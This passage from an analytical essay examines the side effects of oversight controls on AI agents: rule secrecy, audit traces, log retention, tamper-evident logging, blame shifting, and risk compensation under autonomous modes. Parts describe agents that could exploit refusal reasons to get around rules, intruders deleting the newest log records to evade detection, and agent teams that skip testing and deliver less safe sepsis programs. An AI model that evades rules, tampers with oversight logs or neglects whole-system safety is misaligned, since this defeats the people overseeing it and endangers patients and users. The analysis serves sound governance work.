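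One safeguard is deliberate delay. *Governance Seams* (Frischmann and Ohm, 2023) uses its title term for boundaries where designers add friction to make oversight possible. The override could require the pharmacist to enter the number of patients and a doctor's name, which would take a minute, deter casual use and give the morning reviewer details to check.

Publishing the rules is a cheaper remedy. If the pharmacist had known about the limit and the ten-minute window, she could have phoned a manager at 2 a.m. instead of waiting for the software. But staff would also learn that an order for 49,999 euros passes. Secrecy wouldn't keep the limit entirely hidden, because Besanson recommends putting the rules in the agent's prompt. A hospital that followed his advice without publishing the rules would have given the limit to its software but not to its staff. The case for secrecy is stronger for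 detection methods, such as the patterns the hospital uses to find split orders.

Publication also affects mercy, because Dan-Cohen's separation works best if people don't know in advance how lenient the judge will be. Pharmacists can't use an override they have never heard of, so the hospital has to announce that it exists. It could keep quiet about how readily the morning reviewer accepts excuses, but staff will work this out from a few cases.

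A notice of refusal should state which rule applied, what values it used and whom to contact. The same details can help an agent find a way around the rule, which is why Kaptein and colleagues worried about agents that could see their own risk scores. The software could give the full reasons to the pharmacist and tell the agent only to stop, but the agent would still see the reasons if she pasted the notice into the chat and asked it to fix the problem.

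Finally, the hospital could promise that a person will decide every disputed refusal. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't provide this, because it gives powers to the people who oversee a system, not to those it refuses. The hospital can keep the promise at 2 a.m. only if someone is awake to decide. If one on-call manager answers within ten minutes 80 per cent of the time, and a second does so independently, only 4 per cent of calls would go unanswered in that time. But with several approvers, someone who wants a bad order approved can wait until the most lenient one is on duty, and a manager who has just woken up may approve an order without considering it properly.

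All of these remedies are also biased, because people dispute refusals but hardly anyone disputes an order that should have been refused and wasn't. Mulligan and Bamberger describe a similar pattern in medicine, where radiologists carefully reviewed the X-rays that software had marked as suspicious but rarely those it had marked as normal, so they missed nearly all the cancers that the software had missed. If the hospital relaxes a rule after every successful complaint and never hears about split orders, its rules will get steadily looser. To correct for this, managers could also review a random sample of the orders that passed. Reviewing one in 50 would mean checking about 20 orders per 1,000, which would take two hours at six minutes each.

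## Harms from controls that work as designed

A hospital that reviews a random sample of the orders that passed a check needs a record of every order and who requested it. That record also lets managers monitor their staff. This kind of harm is a side effect of having the check, and it occurs even when the check gives the verdict its designers wanted.

The refused antidote order resulted from a faulty rule, not a side effect, because the purchasing director would have wanted the gate to approve it. The hospital can distinguish a faulty rule from a side effect by showing the case to whoever wrote the rule. If that person would change the decision, the hospital should change the rule. If the decision was right but still caused harm, the harm is a side effect that a better rule won't remove.

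### What a trace records about people

Governance designs call for detailed records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Tallam wants each record to include the whole chain of delegation, from the person who made the original request through every agent that passed it on, so that an auditor can see on whose authority the agent acted.

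The details in an agent's trace also describe employees and customers. The purchasing agent's trace shows who asked for what, when, and how long each manager took to approve it. If the hospital's emergency override requires the number of patients and a doctor's name, the trace will contain both.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) for organisations that use agents, distinguishes effects that are certain from risks that may never materialise. Its example is recording all of a person's communications, which is certain to affect that person's rights even when it is lawful, whereas a leak of the recordings is only a risk. Security measures can reduce that risk, but only recording less can reduce the effect on the person's rights.

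Organisations often use records kept for accountability to monitor their staff. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. It found that 47 per cent said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 per cent said employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One respondent described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. But of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the change positive. The survey recruited people online and covered algorithmic systems in general. It shows that such monitoring is common but doesn't measure how much harm it does.

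Monitoring can also weaken the control that produced the records. If the purchasing company starts ranking managers by how quickly they approve orders, a manager who reads every order carefully will come last, and she can improve her rank by reading less. The trace will show faster approvals and no broken rules.

### How long to keep the records

Auditors want to keep traces for a long time because problems often surface late. One of the incidents in Anthropic's cyber tests went unnoticed for about seven months, so a company that deleted traces after six months would have had none from the incident by the time it was discovered.

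The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, encourages organisations to delete personal data early. They may use it only for specific purposes, collect no more than those purposes require, and keep it no longer than necessary. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports the view of Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, that keeping large amounts of data "just in case" can conflict with these principles. People's rights to see, correct or erase their data can also apply to an agent's logs.

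The EU AI Act resolves only part of this conflict. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that organisations using high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, requires otherwise. This minimum probably doesn't apply to the purchasing agent, which is unlikely to count as high-risk. If the company wants to keep purchasing traces for two years, it has to justify the whole period by its own needs.

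Deleting everything early can also cause legal trouble. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a law firm's commentary, points out that an organisation will struggle to show it respected data protection principles if it can't reconstruct where personal data went.

#### Separating proof from contents

Some newer designs reduce the conflict by storing the proof that an action happened separately from the details. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that encrypts the contents of each event and stores them outside the log. The log keeps a digest of the contents, the digest of the previous entry, and a few unencrypted details, such as the tool's name and the time. Altering an old entry breaks the chain of digests. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 gets three keys and can check that the decrypted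 contents match the log, but can't decrypt the other 997.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) similarly separates a record's contents from the entry that records the decision. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents, logs the erasure, and keeps the entry, so an auditor can still verify the whole chain. The remaining entry may still be personal data if it names an employee. Someone who suspects what a short record said can also check by calculating the digest of that guess and comparing it with the record's digest, unless the software mixed in a random value that it has since deleted.

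These designs protect employees from outside auditors better than from their employer. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the operator holds a master secret from which the software derives every key, so the company can read everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme protects privacy only when the audit is cooperative. Anyone who has the key to a batch of events can derive the keys to all the events in it, so a court order for that key exposes the entire batch. The company could split the master secret with a staff council so that neither could open a record alone, but urgent investigations would then have to wait for both.

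### A target worth attacking

When many agents depend on a check, it becomes more attractive to attackers, who choose targets by what they can gain, though it doesn't become more likely to crash by accident. Tallam's reasoning plane, which decides what agents may do, has access to their plans and permissions and can stop or change their actions. Tallam writes that its compromise "would be catastrophic" because an attacker who controls it controls every decision. Strictly, the side effect of a working check is the reason it gives attackers to break in. The break-in itself doesn't count, because a captured check no longer works as designed.

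American telephone networks are a historical example. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to be able to carry out lawful wiretaps. Under the Act, interception on a carrier's premises needs a court order or other lawful authority, and one of the carrier's employees has to activate it. This form of human approval guards against officials who overstep their powers.

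In 2024 it emerged that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecommunications companies, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. In a joint statement on 13 November, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the intruders had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The intruders had also copied information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. Such information can reveal whom the authorities are investigating.

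The case shows that information collected for lawful oversight is valuable to a foreign intelligence service. An agent's trace has similar value, since an intruder could learn from it which suppliers the company trusts and which manager approves orders fastest. The case is not proof that the 1994 law caused the break-ins. The statement did not identify the wiretap systems as the hackers' way in, carriers also keep call records for billing, and police would have asked for wiretaps even without the law.

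Tallam's defence relies on the reasoning plane always giving the same verdict on the same recorded facts. An auditor can therefore rerun past decisions and find any that an intruder falsified. This works only if the company protects the log with keys that the reasoning plane doesn't hold. It also can't detect an intruder who reads or copies the trace without changing anything, because every rerun would still match.

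An intruder may also try to erase the evidence. Tallam ran 2,000 trials, deleting one record from a log in each. The chain of digests alone revealed 88.2 per cent of the deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the chain, where no later entry refers to the missing one. An intruder covering their tracks would want to remove these records because they are the newest. Detection rose to 100 per cent when the software also attested to the chain's latest digest at regular intervals.

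Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a signed receipt that ties each action to the policy behind it. This design also depends on keys, which they assume nobody has stolen. Even software that only keeps records can let attackers in. Chappidi and colleagues mention a flaw in the popular logging tool Log4j, discovered in 2021, that put many of the systems using it at risk.

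### Who gets the blame

A trace can be accurate and still lead people to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator nearest an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed, and much of the blame fell on them.

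The manager who approves the purchasing agent's large orders is in a similar position. Suppose she approves an order for 62,000 euros and the supplier turns out to be fraudulent. The gate worked as designed when it sent her the order, and the trace correctly shows her name and the time. It may not show that this was her eighteenth case in an hour, or that the screen gave only an amount and a supplier's name. The company can point to her approval without examining the gate's design.

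The contents of a trace can change who looks responsible. Bindschaedler and colleagues' records contain the approver's identity and the approval prompt as that person saw it. With the prompt on record, the manager could show that nothing on the screen gave her a reason to refuse.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they generally give users rights in the output and make them responsible for its correctness and legality. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, use is "solely at your own risk" and the company's liability is capped at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. The documents also restrict how people may use the tools, but Treude found that they leave enforcement entirely to users and their organisations, with no technical means to carry it out.

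OpenAI's terms offer business customers some protection against legal claims over the tool's output, but not if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". This gives customers a good reason to leave safeguards on, but a whole company may lose its protection because one employee switched off an annoying filter. Treude read the documents in February 2026 and did not study how courts apply them, so providers may bear more responsibility in practice than their terms suggest.

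A clean record can also shield a company when the record is incomplete. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured record loss when several programs wrote to the same audit log at once. Two programs silently lost 9.66 per cent of the records, and eight lost 31.32 per cent. This loss is a fault, not a side effect, but the log may still look clean. A chain of digests wouldn't reveal the loss if the records disappeared before joining the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

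### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Responsibility can also get lost among agents. Companies often tell each agent to stick to a narrow task, which limits the damage any one agent can do. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how this division of work affects safety. They compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The experiments used five of Anthropic's Claude models.

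In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars, discharging one cost 500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety target. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = 1,445 dollars.

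Teams generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the team's performance on another task.

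#### Why the teams checked less

Another model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, the Mythos Preview team was less likely than the single agent to do each of these. Its programmers built their own parts and often left problems in other parts alone. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. They note that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can also cause harm. A gate that checks tool calls would not catch this, because every action the programmers took was allowed.

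The researchers then tried to repair the teams. The table shows the average gain in safety over the ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points. The middle column shows how much of the sepsis gain remained after the researchers statistically accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain | Sepsis: gain left after accounting for checking | News: gain |
|---|---|---|---|
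| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

The project manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. In the sepsis task, naming a lead improved safety about as much as replacing the team with a single agent, and most of the gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for testing. The safety document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of it.

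Mutual critique did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. It also did not reliably help to tell all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem they saw. This gave all eight the same duty as the lead, so a duty to act was apparently not enough when seven others shared it. Reviewers were also handicapped by judging each part as its author submitted it, when the complete program may not have existed yet. The study did not test these explanations separately.

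The evidence for the safety lead is mixed. On its own, the safety lead produced almost no gain on the news task, where checking also explained little of the difference between teams and single agents. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the gains, but they only observed the checking, so its role is less certain. They deliberately chose goals that could not all be met at once, and a team that catches more sepsis cases also spends more. All the models came from one company.

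The study suggests that adding a reviewer to every step may add approvals without anyone examining the result. A purchasing company with separate agents for finding suppliers, negotiating and ordering could make one agent or person responsible for the completed purchase and give them the power to cancel it, which the manager in Elish's crumple zone lacks despite being responsible.

### Protection that invites more autonomy

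People may respond to protection by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had offset the benefits of mandatory car safety equipment by driving less carefully. Later research on seat-belt laws has mostly found a much smaller effect or none. Users of Claude Code's auto mode might also take more risks, since Anthropic promotes it both as safer than manual approval and as a way to leave agents working for hours. The robotics company Nuro uses it for research agents that run overnight.

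Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. It counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, such as deleting data from a live database.

Suppose auto mode leads people to use agents so much more that the number of flagged sessions grows by a factor E. The total harm is then the same as under manual approval when

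2.4 × E = 6.3, so E ≈ 2.6

For the same exposure, harm under auto mode is 2.4 for every 6.3 under manual approval, so exposure would have to grow about 2.6-fold to cancel the gain. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. If exposure also rose by 25 per cent, the 2.4 would become 3.0, still less than half of 6.3. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests an even larger margin. Testers approved 910 dangerous commands and auto mode allowed 116, so an agent would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let through more than the testers did.

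However, pull requests don't measure exposure well. An agent could take three times as many actions to produce 25 per cent more code. Users might also let it work on a live database instead of a test copy, which would make mistakes more harmful without increasing the number of pull requests. The customers who adopted auto mode may also have been more productive to begin with.

The question can't be settled from the flagged sessions either, because the data don't include how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, since a session that runs for hours gives them more to flag. In 100,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 100 manual sessions, about 6.3 of them with serious harm, and 300 auto-mode sessions, about 7.2 of them with serious harm. Auto mode would then have slightly more sessions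 with serious harm, even though the percentages among flagged sessions haven't changed. If the flagging rates were equal, it would have less than half as many. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates with the comparison.

The sample was also limited to accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and users had chosen their own mode. A better test would assign the mode at random and count serious incidents per user per month, including those in a sample of unflagged sessions.

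Auto mode could be worthwhile even if greater use cancelled the whole gain in safety, because users would get more work done for the same amount of harm. But the harm may fall on people other than those who benefit. If a programmer saves time by letting an agent run overnight and the agent deletes something from a database, the colleagues and customers who rely on that database share the damage.

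### Better controls or fewer

Defenders of built-in controls can reply that side effects are a reason to improve controls, not remove them. This is largely convincing for privacy and blame. Without a trace, an agent would still handle employees' data, but nobody could find out what it had done with the data. Encrypting contents, shortening retention and recording what approvers saw all reduce the harm while keeping the control. A similar argument applies to the safety lead, because in the sepsis task a better arrangement did more for safety than returning to a single agent.

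Tallam's design puts every decision in one component so that it has access to the whole chain of delegation and the agent's plan. This also makes the component worth attacking, even if better security makes a break-in harder. Splitting the decisions among separate gates would limit what an intruder gains from breaking into one, but each gate would have less information for judging an action.

A company can sometimes avoid a control's side effects by giving the agent less access. If a purchasing agent can't open the payroll database, the company doesn't need a gate for that database or a log of who looked up whose salary, and an intruder who takes over the agent's gate can't use it to reach payroll. But the agent also can't do tasks that need payroll data, so staff have to do them or give them to a separate agent with its own controls.
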